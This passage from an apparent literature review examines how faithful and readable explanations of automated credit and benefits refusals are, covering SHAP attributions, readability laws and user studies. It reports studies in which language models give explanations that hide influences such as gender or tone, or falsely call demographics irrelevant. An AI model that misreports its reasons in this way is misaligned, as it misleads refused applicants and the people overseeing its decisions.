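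Arunkumar found that checking whether the stated reasons were true was no better than chance at separating useful explanations from useless ones. Language models acting as judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct. A strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. *XAI-Arena* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such judges. Their faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME explanations had a correlation of only −0.13 with the results of a test that removes the most important features. An agency that decides by fixed rules doesn't need a judge, because it can compute the full list of reasons from the rules and use the language model only for the wording.

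### Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model that makes the decision itself can produce a fluent explanation that is not based on any attributions. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that there is little reason to expect such self-explanations to be faithful, because the model generates them the same way it generates its answers, without access to information about how it reached those answers. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision.

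*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. It illustrates incompleteness with an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an old model, chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. The model chose the woman in 74 percent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70 percent. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

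Arcuschin and colleagues automated this kind of test. They tested seven language models on hiring and university admissions, as well as the loan decisions that shifted with an applicant's religion. One language model suggested characteristics that might matter, and others rewrote each application with and without them. The researchers counted a characteristic as a hidden influence if it significantly changed decisions but appeared as a reason in at most 30 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

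In hiring, five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, typically of 3 to 5 percentage points. All the hidden effects of race or ethnicity across the three tasks favored minority applicants. Some hidden influences had no direct connection to a protected group. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in a formal tone. Rewriting an application can accidentally change other things too, so the estimates aren't exact.

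The test is also lenient about disclosure, because it counts a model as citing race even if the model mentions an applicant's race only to call it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic characteristics far more than the other models and therefore had few hidden influences, but it sometimes dismissed those characteristics as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A false denial like this would mislead an applicant more than not mentioning the characteristic at all.

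Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models choose among possible answers to quiz-style questions, such as films, rather than among job applicants. When a model rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact, he added a sentence with that fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but the other two didn't confirm this. In about 32 percent of specific rejections, the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing. He used fairly small open models, so the rate may be lower for the best ones. An employer can easily check for this error, and a rejected applicant could spot it by comparing the stated reason with her application.

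### Comparing stated reasons with attributions

Researchers can also run SHAP on the language model and compare the result with the model's own description of how features affect its predictions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, did this for four small open models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licenses. They asked each model whether a feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared its answers with the direction of the SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25 to 57 percent, when guessing would give 33 percent. These models were therefore poor at predicting their own behavior. But the study asked about each feature in general and in a separate prompt, so it didn't directly test whether the models give false reasons for a particular refusal.

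Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, instead ranked the words in a question by their influence on the answer and by their influence on the explanation. They did this for more than 85,000 decisions by two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions. With LIME, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11 to 0.22, about the same for right and wrong answers. With a method based on Integrated Gradients, it was 0.39 to 0.46. Training the models to give more consistent explanations worked across subjects, but improvement measured with one method didn't carry over to the other. A company could therefore train its model to score well on one measure of faithfulness without improving on another.

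### Evidence in favor of self-explanations

Explanations can be useful without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The observer, another language model, saw one case and the answer, then predicted the answer to a case that differed in one or two features. The researchers compared its accuracy with and without the explanation:

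gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and seven datasets, including ones on income and employees quitting, gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different, stronger model that had given the same answer. This is evidence that self-explanations are more than plausible guesses, which an outside model could also make.

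Bigger models may explain themselves better, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to the input would alter their answer, and found that each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in how often the suggested change worked. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among smaller open models but none among commercial ones.

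Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was still 6 to 9 percent for the commercial models. In the income data, these failures were more common when education or occupation changed than when sex or race did. A developer looking for patterns may accept this error rate, but a lender that refuses 10,000 people could mislead hundreds of them.

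Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their program removes from the input everything the explanation didn't credit, then asks the model again. On multiple-choice questions with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. Telling the models to ignore the hints raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. In hiring, the program would delete an applicant's gender or religion if the explanation didn't credit it. But a short explanation also leaves out legitimate factors, and a lender would make a worse decision if it deleted an applicant's income because the model had mentioned only her debts.

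An employer or lender therefore can't rely on a language model's explanation as proof of why the model refused someone, and has to test the stated factors as it would with any other opaque model.

### How errors accumulate

The accuracy figures for narratives measure agreement with the SHAP table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the table is correct, and He and Martens make the same assumption. For the German Credit applicant whose top three features changed completely between two runs of SHAP, a language model could write two narratives, one from each table, that both score 100 percent but give her entirely different reasons.

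If the attributions give the right reasons for 90 percent of refusals and the language model reports them correctly 95 percent of the time, both steps succeed for only about 86 percent of refused applicants, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because a language model that "corrects" strange attributions might sometimes fix a real error. But it cannot tell such an error from an accurate report of a flawed scoring model.

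Checks on the scoring model don't test the attributions either. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) changed how they trained a model that classifies court cases. Its accuracy and its differences between demographic groups stayed about the same, but the words that SHAP ranked highest became worse at reproducing its predictions. A narrative checker would not have detected this, because it would have compared each text with the new, less faithful attributions.

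A lender can test all the steps together by checking the claims in the finished letter against the scoring model. One letter in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues told a German applicant that her 48-month loan was too long and advised her to ask for one closer to 18 months. The letter scored 100 percent for value, sign and rank, but none of these measures covers the advice. The lender only has to change the loan length and run the model again to find out whether an 18-month loan would have been approved.

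## Readability targets and what they measure

A letter that gives the right reasons still fails if the applicant can't understand it. Some laws therefore limit the reading grade of official texts. The reading grade is an estimate of the US school year a person must have reached to read a text, and the usual formulas calculate it only from the length of the sentences and words.

### The Flesch formulas

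Flesch (1948), in *A new readability yardstick*, introduced a score called Reading Ease:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. In his later guide *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch put the minimum for plain English at 60, which corresponds to sentences of about 20 words with an average of one and a half syllables per word. He wanted at least 80 for conversational English aimed at consumers. Among the publications he tested, comics averaged 92, *Reader's Digest* 65 and the *Wall Street Journal* 43.

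The Flesch-Kincaid grade comes from the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the sailors who used them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave the same two ingredients new weights so that the result would be a school grade:

reading grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

To find the weights, the researchers first gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test. Each person then filled in the blanks in nine of 18 passages from Navy manuals, with every fifth word missing. A passage counted as grade 8, for example, if half of the people who read at grade 8 got at least 35 percent of the blanks right. Earlier research had found a score of 35 percent roughly equivalent to 75 percent on a multiple-choice test. The researchers then fitted the formula to the passages' grades.

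The other half of those readers fell short of that standard, so many people who read at grade 8 may still not understand a grade 8 notice. Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but across the 18 passages they used to build theirs, it was off by about two grades on average, and by more than one grade for 13 passages. The formula gave a passage on when to salute a grade of 9.3, but its grade based on the sailors' answers was 5.8, perhaps because they already knew the subject. A passage on how rope is made got 11.8 from the formula and 16.1 from the sailors' answers.

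### Scoring a reason for refusal

One of the reasons on the sample form for US credit denials is "Excessive obligations in relation to income". It has 6 words and 14 syllables, so its reading grade is

0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 14/6 − 15.59 = 14.3

which corresponds to the second or third year of college. "You owe too much for your income" has 7 words and 8 syllables and gets a grade of 0.6. The table adds two more reasons from the sample form and one invented reason.

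| Reason | Words | Syllables | Reading Ease | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive obligations in relation to income | 6 | 14 | 3.3 | 14.3 |
| You owe too much for your income | 7 | 8 | 103.0 | 0.6 |
| Bankruptcy | 1 | 3 | −48.0 | 20.2 |
| No credit file | 3 | 4 | 91.0 | 1.3 |
| You paid your bills late | 5 | 5 | 117.2 | −1.8 |

The word "bankruptcy" has a readability grade beyond a master's degree, although anyone who has gone through a bankruptcy knows it. "No credit file" has a first-grade readability level, but an adult may not know that a credit file is the record a credit bureau keeps on them.

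The last reason gets the best score in the table whether or not it is true. It would score just as well in a notice to an applicant who has always paid on time, where it would be false. A lender that rewrites its reasons to reach a target grade could therefore make them less accurate without noticing.

Single reasons are not a fair test of the formulas, since the Navy's passages averaged 170 words. But scoring the whole letter doesn't help much, because the wording of one reason hardly affects the grade. Suppose a letter has 300 words, 20 sentences and 450 syllables, which gives it a grade of 8.0. If the lender replaces the line that matters most to the applicant, "You owe too much for your income", with the sample form's wording, the grade rises only to 8.2.

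Punctuation can affect the grade much more. If a letter lists four six-word reasons without periods, a program may count them as one 24-word sentence. Adding the periods lowers the list's grade by 7. Kincaid and colleagues warned that writers can easily improve a score by cutting sentences in two.

### Where the law sets a number

Most US states require at least some types of insurance policy to reach a minimum Reading Ease score, usually 40, according to *Readability Requirements* (2025), a state-by-state list from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Life and Health Insurance Policy Language Simplification Model Act* (1995), a template for state laws, sets the same minimum. A score of 40 is well below the 60 that Flesch wanted for plain English and slightly below the *Wall Street Journal*'s score in his samples. A policy that scores 40 with sentences averaging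 20 words has a reading grade of about 12.7.

| Rule | Texts covered | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Most state insurance laws | Policies | Reading Ease of at least 40 |
| Connecticut, Florida, Michigan, New York | Insurance policies | Reading Ease of at least 45 |
| Maine, Massachusetts, North Carolina | Insurance policies | Reading Ease of at least 50 |
| Rhode Island | Health insurance policies | Grade 8 or lower |
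| Minnesota | Notices and other texts on eligibility for state-run benefits | Grade 7 |
| Oregon | Texts from Medicaid health plans | Grade 6.0 to 6.9 |

The insurance targets mostly apply to the contract people receive when they buy a policy, not to refusal letters. Colorado requires many policies to meet a tenth-grade reading level or a Reading Ease score of 50, but exempts cancellation notices and notices of reduced coverage. These notices report adverse decisions, and the people who receive them may need to act quickly. Indiana, by contrast, requires notices that restrict coverage under some property insurance to score at least 40 and use 12-point type.

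Public benefits have stricter targets, and some of them cover adverse decisions. Minnesota Statutes' *Plain Language in Written Materials* (2025) requires texts about eligibility for benefits or their amount to be understandable at a seventh-grade level on the Flesch scale. The duty applies only "to the extent reasonable", but the statute leaves people free to sue the responsible state official to enforce it. The State of Minnesota's *Content and writing guidelines* tell staff who write about human services to aim lower, for fifth to sixth grade where the subject allows, but warn that "Reading level alone does not make content clear."

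States run Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. Bhatt, Cnaan and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Level of Medicaid Renewal Applications*, found that 45 states and the District of Columbia had reading-level guidelines for Medicaid texts in 2008. The Oregon Health Authority checks texts with Microsoft Word, according to its *Readability scoring guide*. One of the guide's writing tips, adding punctuation to lists and headlines, is sensible but also lowers the score.

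### Duties without a number

Other rules require clear language without setting a score. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 tells US federal agencies to write public documents in a clear, concise and well-organized way, but it sets no maximum grade level and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't apply to private lenders. The international standard ISO 24495-1, published in 2023, defines a text as plain if its intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the basis of plain-language standards in several countries. Colorado's rules on automated decisions and the EU's GDPR also require plain language without a numerical target.

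A duty to use plain language can be very weak if nobody defines the term. NAIC notes that two of its model health insurance laws require "plain language" but don't define it. Another model regulation's official "plain language description" of how two insurers share a bill has a reading grade of 10.2, which would fail the targets in Minnesota, Oregon and Rhode Island.

ISO's definition is closer than any readability formula to what a refused applicant needs, because it concerns what she can do with the text. But an inspector can compute a reading grade in seconds, while checking whether people can use a notice requires finding readers and asking them. This is probably why lawmakers who want an enforceable rule keep choosing a formula, even though it measures little.

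### Whom a target leaves out

Many US adults would struggle even with texts that meet these targets. *Improving Written Communication to Promote Health Literacy* (2024), a fact sheet from the Center for Health Care Strategies, states that more than half of US adults have limited reading skills and that most health materials are written at a tenth-grade level or above. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 28 percent of US adults were at the lowest levels of literacy, up from 19 percent in 2017.

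These surveys don't sort adults by school grade, so they can't show exactly how many people a given target excludes. A rough guess is possible from a 1974 test of 3,565 Navy recruits, cited by Kincaid and colleagues, which put their average reading ability at grade 9.8. A grade 12 notice would have been too hard for the typical recruit. A grade 8 notice would have suited that recruit but not the weaker readers, and a grade 6 notice would have excluded the fewest. The recruits were young and the data are half a century old, so the figures may not fit today's applicants. Still, they suggest that a lender shouldn't assume that someone who finished twelfth grade can read a grade 12 letter.

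People who apply for benefits may also read less well than the average adult. The California Health Care Foundation (2024) reports that texts from Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, are sometimes above the reading level of many applicants and members. Some translations are inaccurate or missing, and an English text with a low reading grade doesn't help someone who doesn't read English.

### Reading grades of forms and notices

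Agencies don't always meet their readability targets. Bhatt and colleagues used three formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, to check Medicaid renewal forms from 2008. Of the 46 jurisdictions with a readability guideline, 24 failed to meet it.

*Are state medicaid application enrollment forms readable?* (Wilson, Wallace and DeVoe) measured the readability of the page that applicants sign when they first apply. Its reading grade ranged from 11 to 18 across the states and averaged 15.5, so a person with an average high school education would have had to sign a statement written for college graduates. The grades come from the SMOG formula, which usually gives higher grades than Flesch-Kincaid because its creator aimed at nearly complete comprehension. A signature page also contains a lot of legal language, so the rest of the form may have been easier.

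Both studies concern forms that people fill in, and few studies have measured refusal letters. The reasons on the credit sample form suggest that lenders' letters may have the same problem, but those reasons are phrases too short to confirm it.

### How well the formulas match readers' judgments

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Five language models also rated the summaries. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the readers and 0 means none.

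| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau index | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall score, which uses a list of familiar words | 0.37 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.16 means that the Flesch-Kincaid grade accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in the ratings. Readers gave one summary an average of 4.05 out of 5, even though its Flesch-Kincaid grade was 13.9. The summary mentioned acute respiratory distress syndrome and explained that this is "a very serious lung disease". The long medical term raised the grade, and the formula doesn't measure whether a term is explained.

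Abbreviations cause the opposite error, making a text score as easier to read than it is. A medical abstract full of terms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored at grade 10.0, although the best language model rated its readability 1 out of 5. In a California Health Care Foundation project on Medi-Cal texts, a reader complained about "lots of capital letters bunched together, like BCCTP". An agency that abbreviated its program names to improve its score would make its texts more confusing for such readers.

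Older evidence supports the formulas more strongly. Kincaid and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.70 between readability formulas and schoolchildren's results on comprehension tests. Both findings can be right, because the children's tests measured comprehension, whereas Cachola and colleagues used opinions about how easy a text was. Their 60 summaries also covered only ten papers and were probably fairly similar in difficulty, which tends to lower the correlation for any measure. A formula can probably distinguish texts of very different difficulty, such as a comic and an insurance policy, but it's a poor way to choose between two drafts of a denial letter.

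Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using Flesch-Kincaid for plain-language summaries and combine language models with the better readability formulas. They caution that their results may not carry over to legal texts. A language model's readability rating also wouldn't show whether a stated reason is false, since "You paid your bills late" is easy to read even if the recipient paid on time.

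### Testing a notice on readers

A lender or agency can learn more by testing a draft with people like its recipients. CMS (2024), the US agency that runs Medicare, describes doing this with a statement of members' drug spending. It cut repetition, redesigned the charts so that people could find their spending and what would happen next, and tested the result with consumers before mailing it. A reading grade would not have reflected most of these changes, because the formula ignores layout and order.

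A comprehension test for a denial notice could have just three questions: what counted against the applicant, whether her figure was too high or too low, and what she can do if it is wrong. "Number of credit accounts" has a reading grade of 6.6, but readers could only guess whether the number was too high or too low. The missing-word test that the Navy used takes less work to prepare, since nobody has to write questions, but it doesn't check whether readers can find the facts they need.

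Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, automated a version of the question test. One language model answered a patient's question, and a second used that answer to solve a multiple-choice problem. If the second model chose wrongly, the first model's answer had probably left out something important. A lender could use this method to catch missing facts before paying for a test with people. It can't replace testing with people, because a language model may understand sentences that a tired or worried applicant doesn't.

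Language models are less reliable at writing for a particular audience. Qiu and colleagues asked 25 of them to answer health questions at a stated reading level, and most missed it. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, could explain the same topics to people with elementary, high school or graduate education. Human raters recognized the intended level only about half the time, and they mistook many of the explanations for high school ones, whichever audience GPT-4 had been told to address. When the explanations were selected from the web by hand, raters recognized the level 79 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a lender that just adds "write at sixth-grade level" to its prompt should check the result.

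### Keeping the facts in simpler words

Qiu and colleagues also trained language models to write more readable answers, using the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the share of medical terms as the reward. The scores improved a lot, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions often fell because the answers had become too simple. A lender that rewards a model only for short words could likewise end up with less accurate notices.

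Even careful rewriting can lose part of a reason's meaning. "You owe too much for your income" is much clearer than "Excessive obligations in relation to income", but the lender may have counted child support as an obligation, and few people would think of that as money they owe. If child support was the main problem, the lender should name it.

Simplification also can't add facts that the original left out. Bećirović and colleagues rewrote the text of cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking, on 200 websites. They wrote a fixed plain description for each standard purpose of data use and matched the descriptions to what each banner said. The reading level fell from college graduate to seventh grade, but if a banner lacked details that the law requires, so did the plain version. A lender that writes one clear sentence for each reason would face the same limit, because a sentence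 that only mentions "income" doesn't tell the applicant which figure the lender used.

Such an omission mattered in a case about Florida's Medicaid notices. On January 6, 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated people's right to due process when it ended their coverage because of income. The state must stop these terminations unless its notices give the household size and income it used, O'Donnell (2026) reports in *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid*. The judge also ordered more specific information about the eligibility standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the decision on November 4, according to National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*, a page from one of the organizations that brought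 the case.

The facts that the judge wanted are the ones a person needs to find a mistake. *Give Them a Reason They Can Understand* (Pickering, 2016), an article on Rhode Island's Medicaid notices, opens with a warning that people who aren't given specific reasons must guess what evidence to send. Someone told only that her income is too high might send pay slips when the state's error was to leave a child out of her household.

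Adding these facts needn't make a notice hard to read. "Your income is too high" has a reading grade of 0.5. Here is an invented notice with the household size, the income and the limit:

"We counted three people in your home. Your income was three thousand dollars a month. The limit for three is two thousand dollars."

Its grade is 3.3, still well below Oregon's target. Being specific can even lower the grade. "Employment information", the phrase Thornhill criticized in her comment on Colorado's rules, scores 26.5, while "You have four months of this kind of work, and we ask for twelve" scores 1.7.

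Some technical words have no short equivalent, and a writer trying to meet a strict target might drop them. Oregon avoids this by leaving certain words out of the score, including the names of illnesses and medicines. It also excludes any hard word that the text explains in simpler terms, as in "expedited (fast)". Under the same rule, a lender could write "garnishment (money taken from your pay)" without the legal term hurting its readability score. The applicant would understand the reason and have the word she needs to look up her rights or ask a lawyer.

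## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by asking them questions with known answers. In many studies, they instead ask how clear, fair or convincing the explanation seems, which is a poor guide to what readers have learned.

### Reading a list of factors

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested how well lay people read explanations of credit decisions. They trained a neural network on six features from the HELOC data and presented its scores to 316 online participants as decisions on requests for a higher credit card limit. Half the participants saw each applicant's SHAP values as a chart, and the other half saw curves of how the score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same.

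After practicing on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones. For the SHAP group, four questions were about things the chart showed, such as which two factors had the biggest impact. The correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation", because they were about things SHAP values can't establish, such as whether a higher value on one factor would raise the score, or what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50.

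| Help during practice | Correct on what the SHAP chart showed | Correct that the SHAP chart couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the chart shows | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| A chatbot that explained why the chart couldn't answer some questions | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| A chatbot that also supplied a different explanation with the answer | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Without a chatbot, participants read the chart fairly well. But when the chart left a question open, they still gave a definite answer about 71 percent of the time. Many of these answers predicted the effect of a change, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved to be unsafe. People who saw curves made the opposite error, such as treating a steep curve as proof that a factor was important. They recognized only 16.4 percent of the unanswerable questions.

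The chatbot groups did better even on the questions that the chart did answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. They no longer had the chatbot during the test, so they had learned something about the chart itself. But they had been required to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each practice applicant, and few people who receive a letter would do that.

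All three SHAP groups rated the chart about equally easy to understand, although their overall accuracy ranged from 49 to 76 percent. Ratings alone would not have shown the improvement in accuracy.

Some of the same researchers had earlier compared several types of explanation in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023). They gave 200 people predictions about patients' risk of disease. Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each, one that the explanation settled and one that it left open. On statements the explanation settled, 68 percent were right about a chart of feature importance and 53 percent about a counterfactual explanation. On statements it left open, 39 percent were right about the counterfactual, significantly more than for the chart.

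Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less likely to mislead. Participants also rated them harder and less detailed. People who read too much into the importance chart were more confident than those who recognized its limits, so the applicants who most need help understanding a list of factors may be the least likely to ask for it.

The comparison isn't exact. The chart showed which features mattered to the model overall, while a denial notice covers one decision. Each type of explanation also needed its own statements. The researchers tried to make these equally difficult, but differences in wording may explain some of the 15-point gap.

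### Stories based on SHAP values

Charts may not suit lay readers. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into stories of up to eight sentences. They asked 68 lay people to play a bank employee reviewing a model's assessments of German loan applicants. Each person answered four questions using a story and the same four using a SHAP plot, always about a different applicant.

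| Question | Correct with a story | Correct with a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reason for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (correct if the model agreed) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first is very large, but GPT-4 had instructions to end every story with a summary, so readers could look for the answer that matched it. People who saw the plot had to work out a summary themselves. Finding the main message quickly is useful to an applicant, but it doesn't require much understanding of the model.

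The second question is harder to interpret. Martens and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched what the model would do. In the 2026 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, the right answer to a similar question was "cannot tell". The people who read stories made better guesses about these applicants, but they could not know when a guess would be wrong. A fluent account of causes might encourage people to guess.

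In a separate survey, 66 lay people found the stories convincing 93.2 percent of the time. They hadn't seen the SHAP values, so they could only judge whether a story sounded right. The 36 data scientists who did see the values found the stories convincing 77.8 percent of the time, and five of them objected that the stories made assumptions that might be false.

The sample loan story in the paper describes the applicant as living in his own house, although his file lists him as renting. A real applicant would probably notice this error. He would have much more trouble noticing the plausible falsehoods that Van den Bulck and colleagues found, because these misstate how the model used a fact rather than the fact itself.

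### How fair the decision seems

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) studied whether explanations change people's sense of justice. In the study, 325 people in the UK read fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance or frozen their bank account. Participants used five-point scales to rate whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

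Each group of 65 saw either no explanation or one of four styles throughout:

- a list of factors with the weight of each
- how much each factor would have to differ to change the outcome
- a similar case from the past
- statistics on people of, for example, the same age or gender

The style of explanation made little difference. It significantly affected ratings of the process's fairness only in the loan cases, where it accounted for about 3 percent of the variation, going by the reported statistics. It also accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in whether people thought the factors were appropriate. These tests compared the four styles with each other, so they don't show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

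The style of explanation mattered more when people could compare styles. Another 65 participants read about one applicant refused by four lenders, or one driver turned down by four insurers, with each company giving a different style of explanation. In the loan cases, style accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in fairness ratings. Explanations that cited a similar past case were rated lowest, often significantly lower than those that described what would have changed the outcome. Most refused applicants see only one explanation, so the first experiment is the better guide to how they would react.

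Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people. Several objected to judging one person by what someone else had done, which helps explain why the past case did badly. Participants liked explanations that told people what they could do next. One approved of a lender that would "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another complained that a statistic about women's accounts offered "no information you can do anything with".

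Later studies suggest that giving reasons makes a decision seem fairer than giving none. Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a loan decision affected how fair it seemed. Explanations and the chance to contest had significant effects, while human oversight had little effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes another study in which clear, individual reasons raised perceived fairness and made people judge automated and human decisions more alike. In *Explaining Models* (2019), fairness judgments also depended partly on how much people already trusted such systems and whether they approved of using a particular feature.

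None of these ratings depends on the reasons being true. Binns and colleagues invented their explanations and said they weren't studying faithfulness. A lender could use the same findings to make unfair refusals seem more acceptable.

### Noticing a false or empty explanation

To test whether readers can detect an unfaithful explanation, researchers have to vary whether it is true while keeping its style the same. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a review of experiments on trust, found that almost none had studied the effect of faithfulness. There are still only a few such studies, and the main ones don't put participants in the position of an applicant.

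*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes closest to this design. Participants labeled items with the help of a classifier that was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time. Some saw faithful explanations of its predictions, some unfaithful ones and some none.

With the best classifier, participants followed the system's recommendations more often when its explanations were faithful than when they were unfaithful (in this case, random), but they didn't report trusting it more. With the middling classifier, unfaithful explanations significantly lowered reported trust, but faithful ones didn't. With the worst classifier, explanations made no difference to reported trust.

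So people did react to faithfulness, sometimes without reporting it, but they may have been detecting implausible explanations rather than unfaithful ones. They could see the item that the classifier was labeling, and a random explanation often looks wrong for the item. A false reason for refusing a loan can be plausible. For example, a model might reject someone with large debts because of her postcode, and she might be told, "You owe too much for your income."

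*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) has a similar weakness. In a task about writing news headlines, people trusted a language model less when the researchers had told it to lie about its reasoning. The lies may have been less convincing, and the researchers didn't establish how faithful the ordinary explanations were.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations separately. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend models that classified butterflies or chest X-rays. Each explanation highlighted a plausible or implausible part of an image and came with a faithfulness score that was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

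People who didn't know the subject tended to trust models whose explanations had high faithfulness scores, although not all of these results were statistically significant. This group knew which explanations were faithful only because the researchers had told them, using a score that denial notices don't include. People who knew the subject based their trust on whether the highlighted area made sense to them.

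The second group may be more like loan applicants, who usually have some idea of what lenders care about. If applicants also judge explanations by what makes sense to them, they will accept a false reason about debt more readily than a true one about the age of their car.

An explanation can also mislead people without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 percent accurate, compared with the 94.8 percent it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates and asked them whether each would pass.

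One group saw only the candidates' profiles, the predictions and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on its accuracy. A third saw those statistics along with charts comparing each candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates. All this information was correct, but it didn't reveal that the model used only race and gender.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other groups. Its members also reported more trust than those in the first group, averaging 25.3 against 16.8 on the trust scale. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing.

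The experiment didn't test an honest explanation, so it can't show how many people would have objected if told that the model used only race and gender. Its results support the advice in Regulation B's official comments to keep the list of reasons short, since extra facts made people less critical even when every fact was true. An applicant would have more trouble spotting the problem than these participants did, because she sees one decision instead of eight.

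None of these studies gave people true and false reasons for a refusal in the same words. In such a study, people probably wouldn't be able to tell them apart, except where a reason contradicted something they knew about themselves.

### What people do after a refusal

Few experiments observe what people do after they receive an explanation. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) did observe people's choices, in three experiments with 368, 713 and 416 participants. Each participant played a small-business owner who had 600 coins and could apply for up to ten loans. Each application cost 50 coins, and each approval paid 100. Before each application after the first, participants could spend 5 coins to try to raise their credit score. In the first experiment, these attempts succeeded 44 percent of the time.

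Some participants faced a fair lending model, while others faced one that approved one group 20 percentage points more often than another at every credit level. Participants in the disadvantaged group rated the biased model as less fair, but they applied about as often as participants who faced the fair model and made about as much effort to improve their scores.

One likely reason is that the gap between the two groups was the same at every level, so a better score raised everyone's chance of approval by the same amount. Whatever the reason, people's fairness ratings didn't predict what they did, so findings on perceived fairness can't replace evidence about how people act.

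The experiments also didn't test explanations. The lender gave no reasons for its decisions, although participants could see how it had treated each group. Participants knew from the start that the credit score mattered most, whereas a real applicant might have to learn this from the notice.

Research on advice for improving one's chances relies more on opinions. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarizes several user studies. People generally consider counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features, especially after a bad result, but a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs may be worse than a list. They also prefer personalized plans to generic ones.

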